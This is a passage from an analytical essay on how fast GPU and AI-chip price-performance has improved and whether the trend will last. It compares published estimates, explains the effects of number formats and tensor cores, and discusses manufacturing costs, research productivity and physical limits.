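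The number format often matters most when measuring the trend. A chip can store a number in 32 bits (single precision), 16 bits (half precision), 8 bits or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less accurate, but they need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip of a given size can process more of them each second.

Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre chips have also had tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers and add the results. AI training consists mostly of this operation. Newer tensor cores can double their speed on sparse data, in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, but many workloads don't fit that pattern.

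Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared number formats on the same chips. On average, tensor cores working with 16-bit numbers were about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They were 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles a chip's speed, so most of the eightfold gain comes from the tensor cores and from designers optimising the chip for the shorter format.

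The number format can change which chip is the best value. In the same study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card offered the most 32-bit operations per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value for 4-bit operations.

### Estimates up to 2020

In 2017, AI Impacts looked at peak 32-bit speed per dollar, using launch prices. The best-value chips had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which implies a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years. Benchmark results and current prices from Passmark gave a tenfold improvement every 12 years. Neither dataset showed any slowdown between 2011 and 2017.

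The same study gave an early sign of how much number formats matter. Price-performance for 64-bit arithmetic had not improved in five years and had then become markedly worse. AI Impacts guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed, and disregarded the 64-bit data.

In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Asya Bergal analyzed 38,138 street prices for 352 GPUs. Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of offers, which were often errors or tiny batches, then fitted a trend to the lowest remaining price per FLOPS at each date. For 32-bit arithmetic, prices from 2011 to early 2020 fell at a rate of tenfold every 17 years. Launch prices since 2007 gave a rate of tenfold every 12.5 years.

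When the launch-price data also starts in 2011, its tenfold time rises to 13.5 years, which explains part of the difference. Cryptocurrency mining explains little of it, since street prices up to the end of 2016 still gave a tenfold time of 16 years. Bergal preferred the street-price figure because it was probably closer to what people paid.

Changing the format made a much bigger difference. The tenfold time at street prices was 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, but only 4.5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds (a multiplication and an addition in one step, which is how tensor cores work). Bergal suggested that 16-bit arithmetic was "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip, which would be a temporary effect.

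Forecasters often cite Bergal's 32-bit result as 14.7 years, a figure from a table of earlier estimates that Epoch AI published in 2022. The figure does not appear in the AI Impacts study, but it is close to the midpoint of 12.5 and 17 years.

### One list of 470 GPUs

For its 2022 estimate, Epoch AI combined two existing lists into a dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Peak 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which means it grew tenfold every 8.2 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in notable machine-learning systems, and 2.95 years for the 57 "top" GPUs, those with the most speed per dollar in a given month.

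The best-value GPUs improved more slowly than the average because the average model was catching up with the best. That can't continue indefinitely, since an average cannot overtake the best. The machine-learning GPUs were catching up too, from middling value for their time to among the best available. Epoch AI thought this could reflect laboratories spending more on good hardware, and considered a two-year doubling time too aggressive as a measure of technical progress. For a long forecast, this is a reason to give more weight to the two slower rates.

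Median Group, which compiled one of the two lists, had earlier found a tenfold time of 5 years for GPUs. Epoch AI reported problems with Median Group's estimates, and Median Group then corrected them. Epoch AI also dropped all pre-2006 cards from the combined list because manufacturers had not published a theoretical speed for most of them.

Coyle and Hampton fitted a spline to the same 470 GPUs, with one knot at the start of 2015. Before that date, the tenfold time was 7.0 years (95% interval 6.2 to 8.1). After it, the tenfold time was 12.3 years (8.8 to 20). The intervals do not overlap. Epoch AI's average of 8.2 years therefore combines a faster period with a slower one. A forecaster who used that average in 2022 was implicitly assuming that progress would speed up again.

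The slowdown may be partly due to the use of 32-bit speeds. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits to its data-centre GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. Space on a chip is limited, so circuits for shorter numbers leave less room for 32-bit arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton used 32-bit speeds because Epoch AI had found similar trends for 16 and 32 bits. But that comparison included only 91 GPUs with 16-bit speeds, and its 95% interval for the 16-bit tenfold time ran from 5.6 to 12 years, so it could easily have missed a large difference. The number format may matter less for most of the 470 GPUs, which were never common in AI research, because designers had less reason to optimise them for 16-bit arithmetic.

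Epoch AI's 2023 study used a separate list of chips common in machine-learning experiments. For the 33 chips with usable prices, 32-bit performance per dollar took 7 years to grow tenfold, with a 90% interval of 5 to 9 years.

### Data-centre chips up to 2025

Newer studies focus on the expensive chips used in AI data centres. For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusted for inflation with an industry price index. It found that the performance per dollar of leading chips rose about 30% a year, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in 8.8 years.

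Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 GPU models released between 2007 and 2025 and found prices for 68. Peak 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, or tenfold every 6.7 years. Peak 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year, or tenfold every 8.5 years. If every workload could use the sparse-data feature, the times for tenfold growth would fall to 5.7 and 6.9 years. Speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly for the fastest GPU of each year than for the whole group, because the fastest GPU's price rose 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for all models.

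These rates are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for inflation of about 2.5% a year would shorten the time for a tenfold improvement at 16-bit precision from 6.7 years to 6.3.

The labels "16-bit" and "32-bit" are also imprecise. GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for those chips and 16-bit speeds afterward. From 2020, the 32-bit series uses tensor-core speeds in the TF32 format, which has only 19 bits. Both series therefore include some gains from using shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend combining tensor-core and ordinary speeds because the two kinds of circuit compete for the same space on a chip, and a buyer cares about the chip's best speed. Epoch AI kept them separate, which partly explains its slower 16-bit rate.

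Recent chips have hardly improved at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores. Epoch AI's hardware data lists Nvidia's H200 at 67 trillion such operations a second and the 2025 Blackwell Ultra at 80 trillion, only 19% more. The newer chip costs roughly 50% more, so 32-bit speed per dollar fell. Our World in Data's chart also tracks 32-bit speed, but according to its notes, AI training typically uses shorter numbers, which the chips process faster. A reader who took the chart to show the price of AI training could conclude that progress had stopped.

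*To Store or To Regenerate?* (September 2026), a study of whether it is cheaper to keep AI-generated content or produce it again, includes a newer fit to Epoch AI's list of data-centre GPUs. In this fit, the price of 16-bit speed falls 30% a year. That is equivalent to a 43% annual rise in price-performance, or a tenfold rise in 6.5 years, which is faster than the 30% annual rise in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. When each chip is instead rated in the shortest number format its tensor cores support, the price falls 41% a year and price-performance rises tenfold in 4.4 years.

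Epoch AI's 2026 series is the most recent evidence on the price-performance buyers got. It covers 24 AI chips and weights each by the money spent on it. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance rose 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), a rate that would give a tenfold improvement in 5.8 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate that would take 40 years to give the same improvement. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over.

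Three years of data with only one change of chip generation are a weak basis for a trend. In a longer comparison by Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 37 times the price-performance of the P100 from 2016. That is a tenfold improvement about every 5.7 years, although it is based on just two chips.

The series has a bias that is hard to remove. Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but its Nvidia prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. If spending shifts towards Google's chips, the average will improve even if no chip gets better or cheaper.

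### Explaining the spread

The table gives the estimates as tenfold times. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, except those for Epoch AI's 2023 and 2026 figures, which are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Chips and years | Speed and price | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs, to 2017 | 32-bit peak, launch price | 10–16 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Near-best GPUs, to early 2017 | Passmark test, current price | 12 years |
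| Median Group, 2018 | GPUs, to 2018 | 32-bit peak | 5.0 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, 2007–2020 | 32-bit peak, launch price | 12.5 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Near-best GPUs, 2011–2020 | 32-bit peak, street price | 17 years (16.3–18.1) |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Near-best GPUs, 2015–2020 | 16-bit peak, street price | 10 years (8.8–11) |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Near-best GPUs, 2015–2020 | 16-bit multiply-add peak, street price | 4.5 years (4.0–5.2) |
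| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 8.2 years (7.5–9.0) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of these used in machine learning | 32-bit peak | 6.9 years (5.1–10.4) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 of these with the best value | 32-bit peak | 9.8 years (8.5–11.7) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 of these with 16-bit speeds | 16-bit peak | 7.6 years (5.6–12.0) |
| Coyle and Hampton | The same 470 GPUs, 2006–2015 | 32-bit peak | 7.0 years (6.2–8.1) |
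| Coyle and Hampton | The same 470 GPUs, 2015–2021 | 32-bit peak | 12.3 years (8.8–20) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit peak, launch or adjusted rental price | 7 years (5–9) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak, price with server | 8.8 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit peak, launch price | 8.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same 68 GPUs | 16-bit peak, launch price | 6.7 years |
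| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same 68 GPUs | 16-bit peak on sparse data, launch price | 5.7 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs, to 2025 | 16-bit peak | 6.5 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | The same GPUs | Peak in shortest format | 4.4 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips by spending, 2023–2025 | Peak bit-operations, purchase price | 5.8 years (4.5–7.5) |

The widest gap within a single study is between Bergal's estimates of 17 years and 4.5 years, which differ mainly because they are for different types of arithmetic. The period studied also affects the result, as Coyle and Hampton's two rates show. Tracking the best-value chip tends to give a slower rate than tracking the average, which helps explain why AI Impacts found less progress than Epoch AI.

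With the format held at 16 bits, the estimates for data-centre chips range from 6.5 to about 9 years. The spending-weighted figure of 5.8 years is a little faster, but its interval includes 6.5 and 6.7. The close match between 6.5 and 6.7 is weaker evidence than it seems, because *To Store or To Regenerate?* uses Epoch AI's data and Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from the same data. All of these estimates are slower than the four years that forecasters used to quote for recent decades. The only estimates near four years depend on a change of format or on new tensor cores.

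### Peak speed and memory

Trends in peak speed are reliable only if real programs keep reaching the same fraction of that speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia calculates peak speed from the boost clock, which the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot, so programs cannot run at peak speed for long. AI Impacts' tested figure of 12 years is in the middle of its range for peak speed, which suggests that the fraction was fairly stable up to 2017. All the later estimates in the table use peak speeds, so they cannot show whether the fraction has stayed stable since then.

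Memory is a reason to doubt that the fraction has stayed constant. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU, from 2007, could do about 4.5 operations for each byte it fetched. The B300 of 2025 can do about 290 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a program has to reuse each number many more times to keep the newer chip busy.

A chip's memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data to and from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year. At that rate, the cost of running a program whose speed depended entirely on bandwidth would have fallen tenfold every 31 years, rather than every 6.7 years.

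AI training is far from that extreme, because multiplying large grids of numbers uses each number many times. Shorter number formats also help, because each byte holds more numbers. The peak-speed trend is therefore a reasonable, though probably somewhat optimistic, guide to the cost of training.

### Extrapolating the gains from shorter numbers

*To Store or To Regenerate?* reports that price-performance grows by 0.155 orders of magnitude a year at a fixed 16 bits and by 0.229 in the shortest available format. This suggests that shorter formats account for roughly a third of the faster rate.

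Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, a trend it called "Huang's law" after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. This gain can be separated into parts in a similar way. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on the B200, using sparse data. The first tensor cores raised 16-bit speed to 125 trillion, a factor of 6.6 in one generation. By 2024 it had risen another 18-fold, to 2,250 trillion. Moving from 16 to 4 bits multiplied the speed by about 4.4, and assuming sparse data doubled it. These last two steps make up nearly a third of the total gain in orders of magnitude. The figures don't account for the rise in price.

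Epoch AI's 2026 series is supposed to avoid the problem by counting bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. But the B300, the GPU in the GB300, does about three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so its score is 56% higher at 4 bits.

Epoch AI appears to rate the GB300 by its 4-bit speed. It puts the chip at roughly 200 times the P100's performance, while the 8-bit speed would give only about 120 times. If Epoch had used the 8-bit speed in its quarterly data, price-performance would have grown by about 40% a year, not 49%. A tenfold improvement would then take 6.9 years, much closer to the 16-bit estimates.

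These gains reasonably belong in a record of the past, because AI developers did switch to shorter numbers and their arithmetic did get cheaper. A 2015 projection based only on 32-bit speeds would have missed an average eightfold gain from tensor cores and 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI also describes a cycle that could produce more such gains, in which developers try a new format, manufacturers build chips for it, and the better chips encourage more developers to use it.

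But a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits (four possible values) and then to 1 bit (two possible values). If each halving doubled the speed, the remaining gain would be a factor of four. Training may not achieve even this gain, because it often needs longer numbers than running a finished model does. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that shorter numbers lose accuracy and that converting to them takes extra computation. They doubt that the overall trends they measured will continue at the same rates.

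The best approach is to extrapolate the fixed-format trend and add any gain from shorter numbers as a single factor with an upper limit. Over 15 years, the difference is large:

| Treatment of shorter formats | Gain in price-performance after 15 years |
|---|---|
| Gains continue at the past rate (tenfold every 4.4 years) | about 2,700 times |
| 16-bit trend plus a single fourfold gain | about 840 times |
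| 16-bit trend only (tenfold every 6.5 years) | about 210 times |

Even the 16-bit trend includes a large step that may not happen again. Del Sozzo and colleagues' series starts with 32-bit speeds and ends with 16-bit tensor cores, a gain of about eightfold in Epoch AI's comparison. Removing that gain from the 18 years of data would lengthen the tenfold time from 6.7 years to roughly 10. That is probably too pessimistic, because designers would have made 32-bit arithmetic faster if they hadn't used the chip space for tensor cores. A forecaster who expects no comparable invention can more easily defend a tenfold time between 7 and 10 years than one of 5.8.

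## Judging whether the causes of the trend will last

A forecaster can trust a price trend only while its causes persist. The price of computation has fallen for several reasons, and at least one of them ended two decades ago. To keep them apart, it helps to split price-performance into three factors:

operations per second per dollar = transistors per dollar × operations per transistor per cycle × cycles per second

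Transistors are the switches that make up a chip, and the chip's clock sets how many cycles it completes each second. Until about 2004, transistors got cheaper while clocks got faster. Since then, clock speeds have increased little.

### How computation got cheaper

Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers. If they shrink the transistors so that twice as many fit on a wafer, and the wafer costs 40% more to process, each transistor costs 30% less. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling every two years.

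Smaller transistors also used to be faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard of IBM showed in 1974 that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%, it takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches about 40% faster. The power per square millimetre therefore stays the same. This rule, known as Dennard scaling, let clock speeds rise for three decades.

Dennard scaling broke down around 2004 because transistors leak current even when they are off. At room temperature, cutting the current through a transistor of any size tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, so engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of a chip's switching power to about 10% as transistors shrank from the 1-micrometre generation to the 100-nanometre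 one.

Designers then used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. They put several processor cores on one chip, and went further with GPUs, in which many arithmetic units share the same control circuits. The tensor cores in newer GPUs are even more specialised.

Specialised chips pay only if they sell in large numbers. *Mozart* (2025), a study of chip design, uses a standard formula:

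cost per chip = cost of making one more chip + (one-time design cost ÷ number made)

If a design costs $500 million, it adds $50,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000 but only $500 in a run of a million. Making ten million would save another $450 per chip, which is little for a product that sells for $30,000. Larger volumes therefore helped make AI chips affordable, but they cannot keep cutting the price of a chip that already sells in the millions.

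The chip industry now needs many times more researchers for each doubling of chip density than it did in the 1970s.

### Will a new technology take over?

The most popular argument that the trend will continue is that it has already lasted through several changes of technology. Computation kept getting cheaper as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, then to microprocessors. On this view, each slowdown leads to a new kind of hardware, so a forecaster should expect another new kind without having to name it.

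That is three transitions, or four if the move from ordinary processors to GPUs counts, which is a small sample even if all of them succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, would then give the next transition a (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80%, chance of success. With four successes, the estimate would be only 83%. Even if each transition had a 50% chance of failing, three in a row would succeed one time in eight.

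The record is also weaker than the count suggests. In Nordhaus's rates, only the switch from relays to vacuum tubes clearly fits the pattern of slow progress, then new hardware, then fast progress. GPUs took over from ordinary processors for AI after clock speeds stalled, but their price-performance at 16-bit precision takes 6.5 to 9 years to improve tenfold, longer than the 3.8 years he measured for computers from 1995 to 2006.

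There are two signs that people chose the examples after the fact. First, the measure of progress has changed along with the technology. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) says that Moore's law first counted components, then came to mean smaller and faster transistors, and that parallel designs became the measure once clock speeds stalled. Second, a list of successful technologies leaves out the ones that failed.

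Forecasts written down in advance avoid both problems. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* revisits its author's 2021 argument that chips had plenty of room to improve, partly because several new kinds of memory were in development. Four years later, most of those had "gone quiet", and ordinary memory chips were still doubling in density only about once a decade. It concludes that having ten possible solutions to a problem helped less than expected, because new nanotechnologies so rarely succeed.

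The argument still deserves some weight. Few people in the 1990s would have guessed that graphics cards would become the main hardware for AI, so the lack of an obvious successor today doesn't prove that none will come. But C. C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, says that a new manufacturing process now takes five to seven years to go from development to large-scale production (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). A replacement for the transistor would probably take longer, so it could hardly affect prices before the early 2030s.

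### AI revenue and better designs

A stronger case that the trend will continue relies on money already being spent. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5, TSMC's 2020 process, and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for TSMC's newest processes. He argues that without AI, few customers could have justified such costs and progress would have slowed drastically.

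So far, there is enough demand. High-performance computing, which is largely AI, brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) reports that TSMC now aims to process 120,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 20% more than it had planned. At Bajarin's rate, that much capacity costs around $70 billion.

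This money will probably keep chips improving, but it may not make them cheaper. Buyers who earn a lot from each chip will pay more for a better one. TSMC plans to raise its prices by 10% in 2027, including for older processes, according to *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026).

Designers also have room to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Ho and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, each operation uses about 49,000, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. A perfectly efficient design could therefore do about ten times as much 16-bit arithmetic with the same transistors. Real chips also need control circuits and memory near the arithmetic circuits, so designers can achieve only part of that gain.

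One comparison suggests that AI chip designs may already be near the practical limit. Google and Nvidia separately designed the TPU v4 and the A100 for the same generation of manufacturing, and the two chips have almost the same speed per transistor and per watt. This could be because both companies had found most of the available improvements, or because they had missed the same ones.

### Smaller transistors no longer mean much cheaper ones

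Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node. Names such as "2nm" once referred to a real length on the chip but are now only labels, so density figures are a better guide. The table combines figures for TSMC's nodes collected in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) with the company's later announcements.

| Step | Start of production | Gain in transistor density |
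|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2020 | 88% |
| N5 to N3E | 2023 | 30% |
| N3E to N2 | 2025 | more than 10% |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 (planned) | more than 20% |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 (planned) | about 6% |

Together, the last four steps raise density only about 1.8-fold in nine years, while doubling every two years would have raised it more than 20-fold. TSMC (2026) also announced N2U, a version of N2 for 2028 that is only 2% to 3% denser than the version before it. Plans can also slip, and TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that volume production of another node, A16, has moved from 2026 to 2027.

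The cost per transistor depends on wafer prices as well as density. Milind Shah of Google found that this cost has been flat or rising since the 28nm node in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. A reader of a later article on the same site objected that density had risen about 21-fold between 28nm and 3nm while wafer prices had only tripled, which would cut the cost per transistor to about a seventh.

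*ChipletPart* (2025), another design study, gives figures between the two. Between 45nm and 10nm, logic circuits shrank about tenfold while wafer cost rose about 2.6-fold, so the cost of a given circuit fell by nearly three quarters. If that cost fell by 30% per generation until 28nm, it must have halved again between 28nm and 10nm.

The estimates probably differ because they cover different parts of a chip. Published densities are usually for logic, which still shrinks. The memory cells inside a processor have almost stopped shrinking, and they are the same size on N3E as on N5. A chip with a lot of built-in memory therefore gains much less from a new node. Manufacturers also lose a larger share of large AI chips to defects, because one flaw can ruin a bigger piece of silicon.

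For the newest nodes, sources disagree mainly about prices. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, reports an increase of about 66% over 3nm, while PhoneArena reports only 10% to 20%. Both price the new wafer at $30,000, but Sims prices the old one at about $18,000 and PhoneArena at $25,000 to $27,000. With a 10% gain in density, the cost per transistor rises by about half on Sims's figures and by less than 10% on PhoneArena's.

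Bajarin's cost model for large AI chips shows the sharpest rise, from about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 to roughly $11 at A16. The model is proprietary, and he is more confident about the direction than about the exact figures.

Even if he is right, the effect on the price of an AI chip is small for now. At $5.40 per billion, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 cost about $430 to make, and the chip sells for around $30,000. Memory, packaging, development and profit account for nearly all the rest. Doubling the cost of the transistors would add less than 1.5% to the price. Rising transistor costs therefore won't reverse the trend soon, though we can no longer rely on cheaper transistors to drive it.

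Chip production costs could also fall as factories age. Once a manufacturer has paid for a factory, it can make chips there for little more than the cost of materials, energy and labour, which is why *Too cheap to matter* (2026) predicts that today's advanced chips will become very cheap within a few years. AI developers could benefit if density stopped improving and nobody needed new factories. But this would lower costs only once, and manufacturers don't have to pass the saving on, as TSMC's planned price rise for older nodes shows.

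### The rising cost of research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper treats the growth rate of density as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity. Density grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year. If that decline continued, the industry would need nearly three times as much research in 15 years' time to keep density growing at a constant rate.

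One economist replied on the site Equitable Growth that this should surprise nobody, because chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so another doubling added far more transistors than the first. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the returns to research in American manufacturing as a whole rose between 1976 and 2018.

Neither point helps someone who is extrapolating the trend. A tenfold time depends on percentage growth, whether or not that is a fair measure of researchers' achievements, and data on manufacturing as a whole are weak evidence about chips. TSMC's figures since N5 also suggest that research is no longer keeping pace, because density now takes about ten years to double instead of two. By the formula Bloom and colleagues use, restoring the old rate would take about five times today's research effort.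 AI revenue could pay for some of that, and AI systems could do some of the work, but a forecast that relies on either should include an estimate of how much it will contribute.

### How close are the physical limits?

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real circuits need more, because a transistor that used so little energy to switch would constantly make errors, and because charging the wires between transistors takes energy.

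Ho and colleagues estimated the energy efficiency limit of conventional chips by adding up the minimum energy for switching, wiring and leakage. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times more efficient than hardware in 2023. They intend it to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Recent chips have used up little of that room. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and the B300 of 2025 performs about 2 trillion, or 45% more. Efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 140 before reaching the limit. If the energy efficiency of GPUs doubled every 2.7 years, as it did over the 15 years before the estimate, chips would reach the limit around 2044. If it doubled every 1.6 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best Nvidia chips in 16-bit arithmetic, they would reach it around 2035.

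The energy limit affects the price only when electricity becomes a large part of the cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the electricity for an H100 at about $0.10 an hour, while the chip rents for around $1.50. If energy efficiency never improved again and everything else became free, computation could get at most 15 times cheaper. With the remaining 140-fold gain in efficiency, it could get about 2,000 times cheaper. If the price fell tenfold every 7 years, the total fall after 15 years would be less than a tenth of that 2,000-fold drop.

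In theory, reversible computing could get around the limit because it avoids erasing information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that it has no known minimum energy. But chip designers would have to redesign their circuits substantially, and nobody makes such chips in volume, so it is not a reason to expect cheaper computation in the next decade.

Transistor size is the other physical limit. Epoch AI's 2022 study *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs, in which smaller transistors and more cores account for almost all past gains in 32-bit speed. The researchers assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. In the typical projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. The model projects that all speed gains will end between 2027 and 2035,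 at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations a second.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, at 80 trillion 32-bit operations a second, is already close to the lower figure. This doesn't confirm the forecast, because Nvidia now devotes much of each chip to tensor cores, which the model excludes. Using these cores, the same chip performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a ceiling on ordinary 32-bit speed would hardly affect AI developers.

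The model also uses the node's name as an approximate measure of transistor size. If "2nm" and "1.3nm" were real lengths, moving from N2 to A13 would more than double the density, but TSMC's figures imply a gain of roughly 28%. Real dimensions are much larger than the names suggest. In an industry roadmap, the projected date for lines and gaps 8 nanometres wide has slipped from 2028 to 2033. Transistors are therefore shrinking far more slowly than in the model, but they are also much further from the model's limit.

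Epoch AI listed other reasons why progress might continue, including stacking circuits in layers. TSMC plans to stack one A14 chip on another from 2029, and to sell packages with about ten large processor chips from 2028. Both changes will make each package faster, but they will improve price-performance only if ten connected chips cost less than ten separate ones, or if faster connections let each chip do more useful work. Epoch AI's researchers had wanted to forecast speed per dollar instead of speed, but found prices too hard to predict.

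### Is there a floor to the cost of computation?

Some forecasters build a limit into the price curve. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) asked when a computer could simulate a whole human brain. He fitted S-shaped curves to past price-performance, so that each curve rises, slows and then levels off at the most computation a dollar can ever buy.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to this assumption. He accepted that physical quantities have limits and that costs might fall more slowly, but found it very implausible that costs would soon stop falling forever. In the version he criticised, costs approached their floor by about 2040. In many of Sandberg's scenarios, computers never became cheap enough to simulate a brain on any budget the model allowed, although biology makes brains out of ordinary materials. Hanson also pointed out that the budget for such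 a project never grows in the model, even over centuries.

Sandberg's results support one of Hanson's points, that past prices are almost no help in locating a possible price floor. With Nordhaus's 2001 data, the median estimate for 2100 was 6.4 × 10⁸ MSOPS per dollar. With Koh and Magee's data, it was 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS per dollar, about a trillion times higher, and the 90% interval covered 37 orders of magnitude. Price-performance had not yet levelled off in either dataset, so small differences in the data could move the top of the curve enormously. In an appendix, Sandberg conceded that it is "not obviously true" that a minimum cost exists.

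When he removed the floor by fitting plain exponential curves, the median date for the first brain simulation became later, moving from 2064 to 2115. The S-shaped curves could follow the rapid progress of recent years before levelling off, while the exponential curves had to follow the slower long-run average. Over a few decades, the rate of progress affected the forecast more than whether progress eventually stopped.

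The same is true of AI forecasts. No physical law sets a minimum price for a chip, so Hanson is right that the shape of a curve is not enough to establish a permanent floor. But if the time for a tenfold improvement lengthened to 40 years, price-performance would little more than double in 15 years, and a developer planning a budget would hardly be able to tell that from a floor.

### Testing a forecast of slower progress

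Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast in 2023 that price-performance would improve by a factor of 10 to 100 over about 15 years. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 7.5 to 15 years. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics and studied possible replacements for the silicon transistor. The two based the forecast partly on three generations of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers. Speed per dollar rose 4.1-fold from the V100 to the A100, but only 2.1-fold from the A100 to the H100.

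Much of that slowdown comes from a change in how Nvidia quotes speed. Its figures for the A100 and H100 include a doubling in speed that these chips can reach on sparse data and the V100 could not. The table leaves out this doubling and adds a rough comparison with the B300, using the price of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

| 16-bit arithmetic, without sparse data | V100 to A100 | A100 to H100 | H200 to B300 |
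|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar | 2.1 times | no gain | 1.7 times |
| Speed per transistor | no gain | 2.1 times | 0.9 times |
| Speed per dollar | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

Speed per dollar doubled in both of the first two steps, so there was no slowdown by 2023, but the cause of the gains changed. Cheaper transistors accounted for the whole gain in the first step, and faster clocks and better designs accounted for it in the second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not expect clock speeds to keep rising.

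The third step is smaller, which fits their forecast. It took two to three years, depending on the release dates used, so at that rate a tenfold improvement would take between 11 and 17 years. But this is only one step, and the rise in transistors per dollar probably reflects Nvidia's pricing more than its costs, because TSMC makes both chips with closely related processes.

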